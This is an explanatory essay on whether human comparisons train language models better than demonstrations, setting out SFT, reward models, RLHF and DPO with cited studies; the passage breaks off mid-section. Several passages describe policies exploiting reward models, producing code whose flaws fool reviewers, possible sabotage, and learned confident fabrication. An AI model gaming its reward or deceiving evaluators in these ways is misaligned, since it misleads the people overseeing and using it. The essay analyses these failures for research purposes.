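# Why comparing model outputs can train a language model better than writing demonstrations

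## Two ways people can teach a language model

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it on an enormous collection of documents, mostly from the internet, to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The result is a base model, which continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how two models complete an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

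People contribute to this further training, which developers call post-training, in two main ways. They can write demonstrations, which are good answers for the model to imitate, or they can make comparisons, which means reading several answers to the same prompt and saying which is better. People paid to do either are called labelers.

Many researchers think comparisons can train a better model than demonstrations because judging an answer is easier than writing one, even though a choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information and a demonstration may run to hundreds of words. This view makes two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that comparisons let a model surpass the people who wrote its demonstrations. The second is that an hour of a labeler's time improves the model more when spent comparing answers than when spent writing them. Either could be true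 without the other, since comparisons might lift a model above its teachers only after a great many hours of labeling, or they might take little time but leave the model at its teachers' level.

### Learning from a written answer

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the mathematics, uses the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. To make a demonstration, a labeler writes the whole response to the student, advising them to acknowledge the delay and give a reasonable explanation, and including a sample email with a new deadline. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then adjusts the model to make this text more probable as a response to the student's prompt.

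The model under training is the policy, a rule that turns a prompt $x$ into a probability distribution over answers $y$. Its usual symbol is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the model. SFT looks for the $\theta$ that minimizes

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{demo}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here $D_{\text{demo}}$ is the collection of prompts with their demonstrations, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that collection. The policy generates one token at a time, so the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum with one term per token. If the policy gives the labeler's next token a probability of 0.2, that token adds 1.61 to the loss, compared with 0.11 at a probability of 0.9.

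This formula does not take into account how good a demonstration is. Zeng and colleagues show that minimizing the loss is equivalent to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the labelers' distribution of answers and the policy's. KL divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical. A model trained perfectly by SFT would therefore answer as the labelers do as a group, giving weak answers as often as they do. A real model has finite data and retains what it learned in pre-training, so it can do better or worse than the labelers, but SFT still trains it to imitate them.

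A model's outputs can improve during training even as it gets worse at imitating demonstrations. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT from its base model GPT-3. OpenAI ran supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for 16 passes over demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The models were overfitting after the first pass, as measured on held-out demonstrations, but human raters preferred the models that had trained for longer.

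### Learning from a choice

When people teach by comparison, the policy samples two answers to the same prompt. One suggests a polite email, and the other advises the student to blame a busy week and let the professor deal with it. A labeler picks the polite one without writing anything.

A single choice is of little use by itself, because training needs some way to grade answers that no labeler has read. The reward model fills this gap. Developers take a language model, remove its final layer, which produces token probabilities, and put in its place an output that yields one number. They then train it so that the number, written $r_\phi(x, y)$ with $\phi$ for the reward model's own parameters, predicts which answers people prefer. The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

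$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The left side is the probability that a labeler prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if $A$ scores one point higher and 95% if $A$ scores three points higher. Disagreement among labelers is informative because answers that split them evenly should end up with nearly equal scores.

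Fitting the reward model means minimizing

$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_{\text{pref}}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $D_{\text{pref}}$ is the set of comparisons, $y_w$ the answer that won and $y_l$ the one that lost. When the winner leads by two points the loss on that pair is 0.13, and when the winner trails by two points it is 2.13.

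Labelers can rank several answers at once instead of judging one pair at a time. Ouyang and colleagues had them rank between four and nine answers per prompt. A ranking of $K$ answers implies $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. These comparisons are not independent, because each answer appears in several of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, this overlap caused the reward model to overfit in a single pass. They solved the problem by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. Anyone comparing the cost of comparisons with that of demonstrations therefore has to decide whether to measure it per pair, per ranking or per hour.

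Under the Bradley–Terry formula, comparisons can only identify differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book. Adding ten points to every score leaves each predicted choice unchanged. The scale has no natural zero, so a reward model can rank two dreadful emails correctly without indicating whether either is fit to send. Ouyang and colleagues set a zero by convention, shifting the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0.

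The other limit is the assumption that one scale can represent everyone's preferences. Zeng and colleagues give a counterexample with three people and three answers. Each person ranks the answers consistently, yet two of them prefer the first answer to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. No single set of scores can reproduce this cycle. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, add that human preferences can form cycles when different attributes of an answer dominate different comparisons.

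### From scores to better answers

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates $N$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. If a model writes an excellent reply one time in ten, sixteen independent draws will include at least one such reply 81% of the time. The user receives an excellent reply only if the reward model scores it above the others. Because the policy itself doesn't improve, it has to generate sixteen answers to every new question.

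Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) moves that cost into training. In reinforcement learning a system tries things out, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and shifts toward whatever earned more. Here the attempts are the policy's own answers and the reward comes from the reward model. The objective is

$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

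The first term is the average score of the policy's current answers to prompts from a set $D$. In the second, $D_{\text{KL}}$ is again the KL divergence, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference policy, usually the model as SFT left it, and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly departures from the reference are penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model only estimates the quality of an answer. Liu and colleagues explain that without it, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's errors. In this failure, called overoptimization, the score keeps rising while the true quality falls.

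The objective has an exact solution, which shows what this kind of training can and cannot do:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Suppose the SFT model gives the curt reply 90% of the time and the polite one 10%, and the polite one scores two points higher. With $\beta = 1$ the polite reply rises to 45%, and with $\beta = 0.5$ to 86%. A reply that started with a probability of zero would stay there, whatever its score. Ideal RLHF therefore redistributes probability among answers that the model could already produce. The quality of the result depends on how good the best of those answers are and how well the scores identify them. The labelers' writing skill matters only indirectly, through the SFT model used as the starting point. In practice developers approximate this solution with algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO),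 which limits the size of each update. Ouyang and colleagues ran PPO on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model, trained on rankings for 33,000 prompts, scored every reply.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It rests on the same exact solution, read backwards: if the policy is optimal for some reward, then the difference in reward between two answers follows from how much more probable each has become relative to the reference. Substituting this into the reward-model loss gives

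$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_{\text{pref}}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

DPO trains the policy itself to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. In its basic form, it uses a fixed set of comparisons and needs no new answers during training, which makes it much easier to run than PPO.

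### The label and the training method are separate choices

A developer chooses which kind of label to collect and, separately, how to use it. Demonstrations are usually paired with imitation and comparisons with reinforcement learning, but these pairings aren't necessary.

| Method | Label that people supply | Use of the label | Answers the policy trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Demonstration | Imitation | The labelers' |
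| Inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstration | Learned reward, then reinforcement learning | The policy's own |
| DPO | Comparison | Direct classification of pairs | A fixed set, both winners and losers |
| RLHF | Comparison | Learned reward, then reinforcement learning | The policy's own |
| Fine-tuning on chosen answers only | Comparison | Imitation | The winners |

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues describe a version for language models that alternates between two steps. A reward model learns to score the labeler's demonstration above the policy's current answer to the same prompt, and the policy then trains against that reward. The procedure treats the demonstration as the better of the two answers without anyone comparing them.

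The method in the last row instead treats the winner of a comparison as a demonstration. Lambert describes a common variant, rejection sampling, in which a reward model filters sampled answers and SFT runs on those that pass. The table's second column lists only the label that each method itself uses. Zeng and colleagues instead classify DPO and PPO as using both demonstrations and comparisons, because these methods normally start from an SFT model.

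The training method has advantages separate from those of the data. SFT trains the policy only on text that people wrote, but in use the policy has to continue text it wrote itself, including any mistakes. Reinforcement learning reduces this mismatch by training the policy on its own answers, whether the reward came from comparisons or from demonstrations. Comparisons also expose the policy to bad answers, but only if the method keeps the losing answers, which fine-tuning on the winners discards.

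When an experiment changes both the label and the method, its result can't show which of them helped. For example, InstructGPT's reinforcement learning started from the SFT model and added comparisons, a reward model, training on the policy's own answers and tens of thousands of further prompts. Its lead over the SFT model therefore can't be attributed to the comparisons alone. Comparing inverse reinforcement learning with RLHF better isolates the effect of the label, because the general method stays the same. So does comparing SFT with fine-tuning on chosen answers, since both use imitation.

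The training method can matter even when the labels stay the same. Zeng and colleagues reprint a test on a public set of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 judged a PPO-trained model against a DPO-trained one. The PPO-trained model won 42% of the contests, the DPO-trained model won 30%, and the rest were ties. The test used one dataset and an AI judge, but a gap this large between two ways of using comparisons is reason to be wary when someone attributes a similar gap to comparisons themselves.

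### Human comparisons in current training

RLHF was central to the training recipe in 2022, but Lambert now calls it "just one piece of post-training", alongside SFT and reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, describes a similar shift toward synthetic training data, which developers generate from written statements of how a model should behave, but adds that human feedback still plays a central role. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about the process. Both papers mention this only as background to other questions, and providers disclose too little for outsiders to work out how much they use each method.

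An AI judge can compare outputs in place of a person, with the rest of the training method unchanged. UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, has four model answers to each of 64,000 prompts, with preference labels from GPT-4. Such labels are cheap, so developers can collect far more of them than they could from people. The drawback is bias, which *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines as any difference between the AI judge's preference probabilities and the human ones. Demonstrations, too, increasingly come from models. Lambert reports that Tülu 3 was trained first on about a million SFT examples, most of them generated by other models, and then on about a million preference pairs.

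Training with checkable rewards doesn't require preferences. Test cases can show whether code works, and for many math problems a program can compare the answer with a known solution. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, used such checks to train its reasoning model R1. An earlier version, R1-Zero, was trained on rule-based rewards alone. It solved problems but mixed languages in its answers, so DeepSeek added SFT and preference-based training in later stages. R1's final stage still used reward models trained on preferences for requests like the email to the professor, which have no test suite.

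## The argument that judging is easier than writing

Choosing the better of two haikus about paperclips is much easier than writing one. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, used this example in a 2023 talk to explain why developers collect comparisons, as Wu (2023) records in *State of GPT*. He used it again in *RLHF is just barely RL*, a post in which he is otherwise sceptical of RLHF. His favorite reason why RLHF still helps is what he calls the generator–discriminator gap, which means that on many kinds of problem, a labeler can pick the best of a few candidate answers far more easily than write the ideal one.

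The difference in difficulty between judging and writing is also called the generation–verification gap. Karpathy means a gap in people's abilities. Researchers also use the term for a gap in what a learner can pick up from data and for a gap inside a model, but the gap in people's abilities doesn't imply either of these.

Even if people do judge better than they write, it takes several more steps to get from there to a better model. Written out, the argument has four premises:

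Premise 1: People recognize the better of several answers more reliably, or more cheaply, than they can write an answer that good.

Premise 2: The model's samples include answers better than the ones labelers write.

Premise 3: A reward model trained on the labelers' choices extends their judgment to answers that nobody has labeled.

Premise 4: Training the policy against that reward model finds better answers before the reward model's errors take over.

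If all four premises hold, the trained model can outperform the people who wrote its demonstrations. This is the modest conclusion. The strong conclusion, that an hour of comparing is worth more than an hour of writing, does not follow from the premises, even though cost is part of premise 1. Suppose a labeler can make thirty comparisons in the time it takes to write three demonstrations. Comparing is the better use of that time only if each comparison improves the model more than a tenth as much as a demonstration does, which also does not follow from the premises.

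### The analogy with P and NP

People often support premise 1 with an analogy from complexity theory, which studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains those for which every "yes" has a certificate, which is evidence that a computer can check within such a time. For example, the certificate that a sudoku grid has a solution is the filled-in grid. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, uses sudoku as an example of a task that takes a long time to solve and almost none to check. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives a more extreme example. Recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split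 second.

Every problem that can be solved quickly (the class P) also has solutions that can be checked quickly (the class NP). Most computer scientists believe that the reverse is false, and that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but cannot be found quickly. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, cites this belief in his essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* as the formal case of a general principle that evaluation is easier than generation.

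The analogy to P and NP is loose, mainly because NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The conjecture that P and NP differ concerns only problems in that class, and it gives no reason to think that writing a good haiku is one of them. To put the task in NP, someone would first have to write a test that separates good haikus from bad ones, and labelers are useful because nobody has managed to do that.

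But some tasks have answers that are easy to make and hard to check. Leike's examples are a signature, which its owner can write more easily than anyone can authenticate it, and an encrypted picture of a dog, which looks like random data to anyone without the key. The person who encrypted the picture knows what it shows because they started with the original. A written answer can be hard to check for a similar reason, because its author may know which sentences came from a textbook and which were guesses, while the reader sees only the sentences. Citations help by giving the reader some of that information.

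The difficulty of judging a program depends on the claim being checked. An input that makes the program crash proves that it has a bug, and anyone can verify this by running the program on that input. The claim that a program has no bugs covers every possible input, so a reviewer may find it easy to confirm a reported bug but very hard to confirm that the program has none.

Comparisons avoid part of this problem because a labeler can compare two answers without certifying that either is correct. The labeler may miss a flaw that two programs share and still see that only one of them handles dates correctly. Premise 1 requires only that people rank answers correctly more often than not, by a useful margin. Whether they do is an empirical question about people and tasks, which complexity theory does little to answer.

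Leike also offers everyday evidence. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. He concedes that nutritional supplements are different, because checking their contents takes laboratory equipment. He says low-quality products often flood markets where buyers can't easily judge quality.

Leike's most quantitative example is NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. A paper takes 1,000 hours or more to write, and its four reviewers spend perhaps 12 hours on it in total. In an experiment on the review process, committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Leike calls this rate incredibly high and compares it with the 70–80% agreement among OpenAI's labelers. But the two figures have different baselines. If each committee accepts a quarter of submissions, two committees deciding at random would agree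 62.5% of the time, whereas two labelers choosing at random between two answers would agree 50% of the time. On that assumption, the committees' agreement was about 39% of the way from chance to perfect, compared with 40–60% for the labelers. The reviews clearly provide some information about a paper's quality, though less than the 77% figure suggests.

### Which answers people can judge

Jokes and haiku support premise 1 most strongly. A labeler can read one in seconds, needs no outside information to judge it, and is the final authority on whether they like it. Writing a good one might take the same person an afternoon, and they might not manage it at all.

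Judging is less clear-cut even for short summaries. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues hired labelers to compare summaries of Reddit posts, with each summary under 48 tokens long. Labelers agreed on 72% of the comparisons in the training data. In one post the researchers picked out as hard, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 dreads shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. One summary claims she has doubts about trying on dresses, which the post doesn't quite say. The other says only that she expects to cry and offend her mother-in-law, which is accurate but misses most of the post. Four labelers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the incomplete one. They could all see what was wrong with each summary but still had to decide which fault was worse.

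Judging these summaries also took time. Before reading the post, each labeler wrote down what they took the summaries to mean, which brought out ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. They then read the post and gave their preference on a nine-point scale. Someone writing a summary also has to read the post, but then only has to write a sentence or two. Judging should save more time with a long essay, which takes hours to write and minutes to read.

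People may not judge long factual answers reliably. In an April 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman said that completely wrong answers from ChatGPT are rare and that most faulty ones mix correct and incorrect statements, in an extreme case a single error in 100 lines of code. Labelers may lack the information they need to check a particular claim, so they end up rewarding "what's convincing, what sounds right". Someone writing a factual answer can stick to what they know or can look up, whereas a judge has to assess whatever claims the model made.

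Writing a program may be easier than judging one that could contain a hidden bug, which would reverse premise 1. Leike considers code from a system that might be trying to sabotage its users, so they can't safely run it. He thinks rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw. He refers to Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory that no general procedure can decide interesting questions about a program's behavior from its text. The theorem is less discouraging if a reviewer can reject any program too convoluted to follow. A labeler in a standard comparison can't do that, because they have to prefer one of the two programs even when they understand neither. Experiments are needed to determine how much these bad judgments damage the trained model.

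### How good the judge has to be

A judge who makes many mistakes can still be useful, because choosing among many samples makes up for much of the error. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose the quality of the model's samples follows a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The labeler writes at +1.0, which is better than 84% of the samples. The labeler can also score samples, and the scores are normally distributed too, with a correlation of $\rho$ with true quality. For two samples drawn at random, the probability that the better one gets the higher score is

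$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

The labeler scores $N$ samples and keeps the one with the highest score. Among 16 standard normal draws, the largest averages 1.77. A sample with a score of $s$ has an expected quality of $\rho s$, because the error in the score doesn't add to quality. The expected quality of the pick is therefore $\rho \times 1.77$ for 16 samples, and $\rho \times m_N$ in general, where $m_N$ is the average of the largest of $N$ standard normal draws.

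| Correlation with true quality | Pairs ranked correctly | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 67% | 0.51 | 0.88 | 1.17 |
| 0.66 | 73% | 0.68 | 1.17 | 1.55 |
| 0.80 | 80% | 0.82 | 1.41 | 1.88 |
| 1.00 | 100% | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 |

With a correlation of 0.66, the judge gets more than a quarter of the pairs wrong, but its pick from 16 samples still averages 1.17, above what the labeler writes. At a correlation of 0.5, the pick averages 0.88, and the labeler would do better to write the answer. With 16 samples, judging and writing break even at a correlation of about 0.57, where the judge gets about 69% of pairs right. A difference of a few percentage points in accuracy can therefore determine whether judging or writing gives the better answer.

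The 72% figure for Stiennon and colleagues' labelers measures how often they agreed, not how often they were right, so it can't be looked up in this table as an accuracy. Two people who judge independently disagree whenever just one of them is wrong, so each is right more often than they agree. If the labelers' errors were independent, 72% agreement would correspond in this model to each of them ranking about 79% of pairs correctly. If they share a bias, for example toward longer summaries, they can often agree on the wrong answer, and the agreement rate then makes them look more accurate than they are.

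The same example shows how the two conclusions differ. Say the labeler needs ten minutes to write an answer and one minute to read and score a sample. Picking the best of 16 samples gives a better answer than writing one (1.17 against 1.0), but it takes sixteen minutes instead of ten. The modest conclusion holds in this case, but the example doesn't settle whether the extra quality was worth the extra time. A reward model changes the comparison because, once trained, it can score any number of samples without taking any of the labelers' time.

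### When the samples contain nothing better

The table assumes, as premise 2 does, that the samples vary a lot and that some of them are better than the labeler's own answer. If the labeler writes at +1.0, at least one of 16 samples is better 94% of the time. If the labeler writes at +2.0, this falls to 31%. The best of 16 samples then averages only +1.77, below the labeler's own answer, so the argument can fail for expert demonstrations even when the judging is perfect.

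The model's samples don't have to be extraordinary for comparisons to improve it. If a model imitated its labelers perfectly, about half its samples would be better than the labelers' average. Any judge who can pick the better of two samples more often than chance would then raise the model above that average. Surpassing the best labeler is much harder, so it matters whether a claim that a model beats its demonstrators refers to the average demonstrator or the best one.

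The gain from picking is also proportional to the standard deviation of the samples, so picking gains nothing if they are all identical. Jokes strongly favor premise 1, but a model's jokes can vary too little for picking to help much. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist on AI, cites a test in which more than 90% of 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT were the same 25 jokes. Even a labeler with an excellent sense of humor would have had little to choose between. Gwern suspects that reinforcement learning is partly the cause, since a model that hasn't learned what makes jokes work can earn reward most reliably by repeating the few that people have approved. According to Wu's notes on Karpathy's talk, fine-tuned models also tend to put most of their probability on one continuation, while base models spread it out. If so, each round of training on comparisons may leave less variety for the next. ChatGPT has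 changed a great deal since the joke test, so the result doesn't show how varied current models' jokes are.

The hardest case for premise 2 is a skill that never appears in the samples. If none of a thousand attempted proofs contains the key step, labelers can still rank the attempts by how clear or promising they are, but their ranking won't supply the step, whereas a single demonstration could. Goldberg (2023), in a post on why reinforcement learning might be needed, gives a practical example. Developers would like a model to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know the answer, but if it never produces those words, the judge has nothing to reward. Goldberg therefore suggests teaching the phrase with some demonstrations before using reinforcement learning. This is a reason to write demonstrations before judging outputs, but it doesn't determine how much time to spend on each.

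### When the reward model stands in for the labeler

Premise 3 requires that what the reward model learns from labeled answers carries over to new ones. Stiennon and colleagues found some evidence for this in summarization. They trained a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters on comparisons of Reddit summaries, then tested it on summaries of news articles. It matched the labelers' choices 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labelers matched each other (66.9%).

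The researchers also found that the reward models made odd mistakes. In one test, they added "What should I do?" to the end of human-written summaries from a Reddit forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. A smaller reward model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored the altered summary higher about two times in three. It may have learned this from the many posts elsewhere on Reddit that do ask for advice. The larger model made this mistake only about a quarter of the time.

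A reward model is unlikely to make up for what labelers systematically miss. If labelers consistently overlook a certain kind of bug, the bug doesn't affect which program they prefer, so nothing in their comparisons trains the reward model to penalize it. Random errors do much less harm because they tend to average out over many comparisons.

In the abstract of his invited talk, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman (2023) describes the method as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get. The invented numbers from before illustrate this. Suppose the labeler's scores correlate 0.7 with true quality, and the reward model's scores correlate 0.7 with the labeler's. If the two sets of errors are independent, the reward model's scores correlate 0.49 with true quality. The labeler's pick from 16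 samples would then average 1.24, which is better than the labeler's writing, but the reward model's pick would average 0.87, which is worse.

Premise 4 concerns what happens when the policy trains against such scores for a long time. In practice the correlation weakens as training continues, although the table treats it as constant. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against one reward model, allowing each to move a different distance from the SFT model, and asked labelers to compare the results with the human-written summaries. The summaries improved with light training, but with more training labelers' preferences fell behind what the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with those preferences. Premise 4 held only up to a point, so a developer who relies on it also needs to know when to stop training.

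In *RLHF is just barely RL*, Karpathy criticizes RLHF by comparing it with the training of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which was rewarded for winning, a reward that no amount of training can make misleading. According to The Decoder, he imagines training AlphaGo by RLHF instead. People would compare board positions and pick the one they liked, a reward model would learn from about 100,000 such "vibe checks", and the program would then learn to reach positions that look good. With language models, he writes, developers have to stop after a few hundred or thousand steps, before the language model starts to exploit the reward model. Adding the exploits to the reward model's training data helps only until the language model learns new ones.

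This matters most for answers that people judge badly. Training a policy to write jokes that people find funny mostly yields such jokes. But training it to write code that reviewers approve of favors both correct code and code whose faults reviewers don't see. In a discussion of whether AI systems could take over AI safety research, a commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* concludes from this that evaluation is no longer easier than generation when the main danger is fooling the reviewer. That seems too strong as a general rule, because the outcome depends on whether the policy finds good answers or deceptive ones first. For a short summary, which a labeler can check against the post, good answers are probably easier to find.

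### What an hour of labeling buys

The premises so far, where they hold, support the modest conclusion. To test the strong one, researchers would have to give two groups of labelers the same number of hours, have one group write demonstrations and the other compare outputs, train a model on each set of labels, and see which model is better. Stiennon and colleagues recognized the need for this experiment but didn't run it. Their comparisons had taken thousands of labeler hours, and they wrote that using as many hours to collect high-quality demonstrations would be "prohibitively expensive". They expected comparisons to help most on tasks where a good demonstration takes a lot of skill or time. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

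An hour of comparing probably isn't worth a fixed number of hours of writing demonstrations. When Stiennon and colleagues doubled the number of comparisons, the reward model's accuracy rose by only about 1.1 percentage points, so the ten-thousandth hour of comparing helps less than the hundredth. Demonstrations presumably have diminishing returns too. The first few hundred can turn a base model that rambles into one that answers questions, and without them there might be few samples worth comparing.

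### Explanations that need no gap

A model trained on comparisons could beat one trained on demonstrations even if people judged no better than they wrote, because SFT has weaknesses of its own. Stiennon and colleagues list three.

SFT treats trivial and serious errors alike. If a demonstration reads "The clinic opens on Monday," the model may give "opens" a probability of 0.2 because it favors a different verb, or give "Monday" 0.2 because it favors the wrong day. The loss is the same in both cases, but only the wrong day would matter to a patient. A labeler comparing two whole answers can ignore the verb and penalize the wrong day, so the reward model learns which differences matter. The labeler may well find it just as easy to write the correct sentence.

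SFT also trains the model to imitate poor demonstrations, and some datasets have many of them. On a standard collection of news articles with summaries, Stiennon and colleagues' labelers preferred the first three sentences of the article to the summary that came with it. When the researchers examined 20 cases in which the preference was strong, 13 of the summaries left out a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. The likely reason is that these summaries were highlights from news websites, often meant for readers who had already seen the headline. A model that beats them has therefore outperformed people who often weren't trying to summarize the whole article. The same people might have written excellent summaries if asked, and a developer could get much of the benefit by removing the bad summaries from the dataset.

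SFT's remaining weakness is that the model never trains on its own mistakes. In use, one mistake can lead it into a situation unlike any in its training data, where it is more likely to make others. A classic result in imitation learning is that the total error from such mistakes can, in the worst case, grow with the square of the answer's length. If the learner also trains on situations that its own actions led to, the total error grows only in proportion to the length. Reinforcement learning trains the model this way, with or without comparisons.

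If these three explanations account for most of the benefit, using carefully chosen demonstrations to train the model on its own answers should work about as well as using comparisons. If the gap in difficulty between writing and judging is responsible, comparisons should help most where writing is much harder than judging, and their advantage should shrink as labelers become better writers.

Goldberg isn't convinced by the common objection that imitation punishes a model for wording a correct answer differently from the demonstration, because supervised learning works well in practice. He gives more weight to another explanation, negative feedback. A learner who sees only correct examples can settle on a wrong rule if the teacher leaves out the examples that would refute it. For instance, if every demonstration about a late assignment contains an apology, the model can't learn from them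 whether an apology is required. A learner can correct such a rule if it can try answers and a truthful teacher tells it which are wrong.

Goldberg credits Schulman's talk for the argument he considers decisive. It concerns questions that the model has to answer from its own knowledge, rather than requests for a story or for a summary of a supplied text. The Decoder reports Schulman's example, which compares two demonstrations. One gives the genre of *Star Wars* as science fiction, which the model already learned in pre-training, so SFT teaches it to report what it knows. The other names *Solo* as the spin-off film about Han Solo. If that fact wasn't in the pre-training data, the model doesn't know it, and SFT trains it to give the answer anyway. At best the model memorizes that one fact, and at worst it learns to give a confident title whenever someone asks for one. In Goldberg's words,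 "supervised training teaches the model to lie". This can happen even when the demonstration is correct, because the labeler can't see what the model knows.

Reinforcement learning avoids this because the model produces the answers itself. Most of its guesses are wrong and score badly, so over time it scores better by using what it learned earlier in training or by declining to answer. Goldberg suggests a high reward for a correct answer, a medium-low one for declining and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer. If these were, say, +1, 0 and −3, answering would have a higher expected reward than declining only when the model had more than a 75% chance of being right.

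None of this requires judging to be easier than writing. Goldberg proposes replacing human judges with a second model that checks whether the model's answer has the same meaning as one a person wrote, so people would only write answers. The scheme does need a judge that reliably notices wrong answers, and ordinary comparisons are poorly suited to training one. Schulman pointed out that a reward model trained on rankings predicts which of two answers is better but doesn't give a useful signal of how much better, which Goldberg's scoring depends on. A labeler who doesn't know the name of the film may also prefer a confident invention to an honest "I don't know", in which case reinforcement learning would teach the model to make up answers, the habit it was supposed to correct.

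Goldberg claims that his argument "provably holds" and that developers must therefore use reinforcement learning, by which he means any method that scores the model's own answers. His post contains no proof or experiment, and "must" is hard to defend because developers have an alternative. They can learn much about what a model knows by asking it each question several times before training. Where it keeps getting the answer wrong, they can replace the demonstration with "I don't know" and then run ordinary SFT on the revised set. This method uses the model's own answers to decide what to demonstrate, without needing a labeler to judge which of two answers is better.

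## What formal theory says about learning a judge first

A choice between two answers has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information. A ranking of four answers has 24 possible outcomes and carries at most log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs but carries at most 18.5 bits, because many of the pairs follow from the others. Labelers' mistakes lower these figures. If each of two answers is equally likely to be better and a labeler picks correctly 79% of the time, the choice conveys about a quarter of a bit about which is better.

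A demonstration can supply far more information than a comparison. If the policy gives a labeler's next token a probability of 0.2, seeing that token supplies log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, and a demonstration of 100 such tokens supplies 232 bits. It would take at least 232 comparisons to supply as much.

Comparisons can therefore be the better signal only in some other sense. Much of the information in a demonstration has little to do with quality. If a labeler opens emails with one of eight greetings, chosen at random, each greeting carries three bits, and SFT trains the policy on those bits like any others. A comparison might also take so much less time that it supplies more useful information per hour. Formal work has mostly pursued a different possibility, that the rule behind the labelers' choices is simple enough to learn from few bits. If that rule were one of a million candidates, 20 error-free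 comparisons that each ruled out half the remaining candidates would identify it. Learning to write answers that satisfy the rule could still require much more information.

### Why a reward model shouldn't help

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why training with a reward model tends to work better than DPO, which uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper is mainly about these two ways of using comparisons, rather than about comparisons versus demonstrations. It is still relevant here because it isolates the benefit of learning to judge before learning to write.

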